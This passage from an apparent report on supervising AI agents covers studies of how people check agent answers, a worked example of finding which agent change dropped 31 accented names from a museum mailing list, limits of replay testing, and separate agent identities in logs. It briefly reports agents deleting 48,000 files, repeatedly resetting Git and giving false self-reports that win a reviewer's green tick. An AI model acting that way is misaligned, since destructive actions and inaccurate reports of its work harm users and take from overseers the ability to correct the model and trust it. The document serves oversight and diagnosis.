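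In the second study, people judged finished answers using different summaries. They caught 39% of the wrong answers when given a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when given a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Those who missed an error often said the process looked reasonable. The comparison is rough because the summaries covered different tasks, but it suggests that a diagram that helps people locate a known error can also reassure them when they don't know there is one.

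The third study combined the list with links to the evidence and compared this display with an ordinary trace. Half of the answers that people checked were wrong:

| Result | Ordinary trace | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% (35 of 48) | 77.1% (37 of 48) |
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

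The study was too small to rule out a modest gain in accuracy. The rise in confidence is more worrying, and the display may explain it, because better presentation can make a false self-report more convincing. The researchers wrote the checklist from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met got a green tick.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a related finding about agents that use a computer. The way people oversaw these agents had more effect on how many problematic actions people encountered than on how well they corrected those actions.

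The two experiments with large gains told participants which agent run to examine. A supervisor who blames a disk for damaged files hasn't yet thought to examine an agent run. A fairer test would also record whether people with damaged files opened the trace without being told to. Until then, the gains support the idea that people misdiagnose problems because they lack information only for people who already suspect the agent.

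### Testing the cause step by step

A supervisor can also test the possible causes directly. Suppose a museum uses a program to build its mailing list. On Monday evening the supervisor saves a copy of the whole project, including that day's list of 412 names, and leaves an agent to improve the program overnight. During the week, the supervisor also edits the program, and the computer installs an update. On Friday the list has 381 names, and the 31 missing members all have accents in their surnames.

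The supervisor first compares Friday's files with Monday's copy. All 31 missing names are on Monday's list, so they weren't missing before the agent ran. The member file hasn't changed, so nobody deleted the members by accident. The comparison should start from the old copy, unlike the row check that missed 196 web addresses. The old copy must also be stored where the agent can't reach it.

Next, the supervisor tries to repeat the failure without the agent by running Monday's copy of the program on Friday's updated computer. The copy produces all 412 names, so the update alone isn't responsible. Switching the agent off is enough to test for damage that keeps recurring, such as the repeated Git resets, but here a change the agent made on Monday night would still be there on Friday.

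The third check is to see who made the changes. The project's history lists 64 changes since Monday, 61 by the agent and three by the supervisor. One of the supervisor's three edits could easily have done the damage, so these counts aren't enough to blame the agent.

To find the responsible change, the supervisor tests a version from the middle of the history and discards the half that can't contain it. Each test halves the number of suspects, so 64 changes need six tests and 1,024 would need only ten. (Git has a command called bisect that automates this.)

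| Test | Version tested | Names on the list | Changes still under suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | After change 32 | 412 | 33 to 64 |
| 2 | After change 48 | 381 | 33 to 48 |
| 3 | After change 40 | 381 | 33 to 40 |
| 4 | After change 36 | 412 | 37 to 40 |
| 5 | After change 38 | 381 | 37 and 38 |
| 6 | After change 37 | 381 | 37 |

The agent made change 37, which rewrote a check for invalid names so that it accepts only unaccented letters. As a final test, the supervisor undoes only that change in Friday's version, and all 412 names come back. If some were still missing, a later change would also have been dropping them.

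Zhang and colleagues also tried halving, but they had a model read a log and judge which half contained the mistake. In the museum's case, the supervisor runs the program each time, so no step depends on anyone's judgement.

Each of the possible causes would have produced a different set of results:

| Check | Gap was already there | Supervisor's error | Software fault | Agent's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
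| Are the 31 names on Monday's saved list? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does Monday's program omit them when run on Friday? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Whose change does the search find? | Nobody's | The supervisor's | Nobody's | The agent's |

Causes can also combine. For example, change 37 might do harm only on a computer with the new update. Running Friday's program on a computer without the update would reveal this, and the supervisor would then have two causes to record. A fault in the harness needs another check, because a change that the harness garbled would still be recorded under the agent's name. The supervisor would have to compare the command the model wrote with the one the harness ran, so the trace is worth keeping.

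### Where the tests stop working

The museum's supervisor could repeat the whole job because it involved only files they had copied. If the agent had also emailed the 381 members, restoring Monday's files wouldn't recall the messages, and repeating the job might send them again. A test mail system that delivers nothing can record what the agent would have sent, but it can't reproduce the replies the agent acted on.

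If another company hosts the museum's membership records, the supervisor may have no copy from Monday, and staff will have changed the records since. Monday's program would then run on Friday's data, and the supervisor couldn't tell whether the program or the data caused a different result. To reconstruct Monday's records, the supervisor would need the host's history of changes, if the host keeps one.

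Some failures don't repeat reliably. If a faulty version fails in only one run out of five, a single successful run is weak evidence that a version works, and the supervisor can easily discard the wrong half of the search. Each test would need 14 successful runs in a row before the chance of a faulty version passing them all fell below 5%, which means up to 84 runs for the six tests. A useless fix can also look effective, as it did with the sales report. When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs at a random step and repeated the agent's own action, 27.7% of the new attempts succeeded.

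Even an exact copy of the files may not be enough to reproduce a run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a simulated task at 24 points and replayed it from each, using a fixed rule instead of a model to choose the actions. The simulation's tools failed at random, 5% of the time in one version and 20% in the other. Replays from 9 of the 24 points differed from the original run in the first version, and replays from 20 points differed in the second. Yet five replays from the same point always agreed with one another. The saved copy had left out the program's place in its sequence of random numbers. When the researchers restored that too, every replay matched the original run. Agreement among replays therefore doesn't prove that they reproduce what originally happened.

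Searching through changes also won't reveal something the agent failed to do. In Naagarajan and Streif's simulated airline and shop, most failing agents stopped before finishing. Replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures. If an agent was supposed to renew a museum's web address and never did, there is no harmful change to find, so the supervisor has to compare the agent's work with the original request.

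### Giving the agent its own name in the log

The third check works only if the log distinguishes the agent from its supervisor, which it can't do when both use the same account. Several companies now offer ways to separate them. GitHub's coding agent appears as the author of its own commits, with the person who assigned the task as co-author. By default, Claude Code adds a line to its commits naming Claude as co-author. In 2025, Microsoft introduced Entra Agent ID, which gives agents their own entries in the directory that a company uses to manage staff accounts. Amazon introduced an identity service for agents the same year, as part of its Bedrock AgentCore product. It is unclear how many organisations use these features.

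A co-author line is text in a commit message, so it covers only work committed to Git, and anyone can remove it. It would not have helped with the 48,000 files, which the agent deleted without making a commit. Tracing that deletion to the agent would have required a separate login for the agent and a record of which login deleted which files.

An agent with a separate account can also have narrower permissions than its supervisor. With those, Kiro might have had to stop and ask for approval before the AWS outage.

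For a diagnosis, the log needs to identify the session as well as the agent. spikelab had ten sessions running at once, and the name "Claude" could have referred to any of them. The log should also record who gave the instruction. Otherwise, a supervisor who told an agent to clear a folder and later forgot could find the agent's name beside the deletion and blame it for disobeying.
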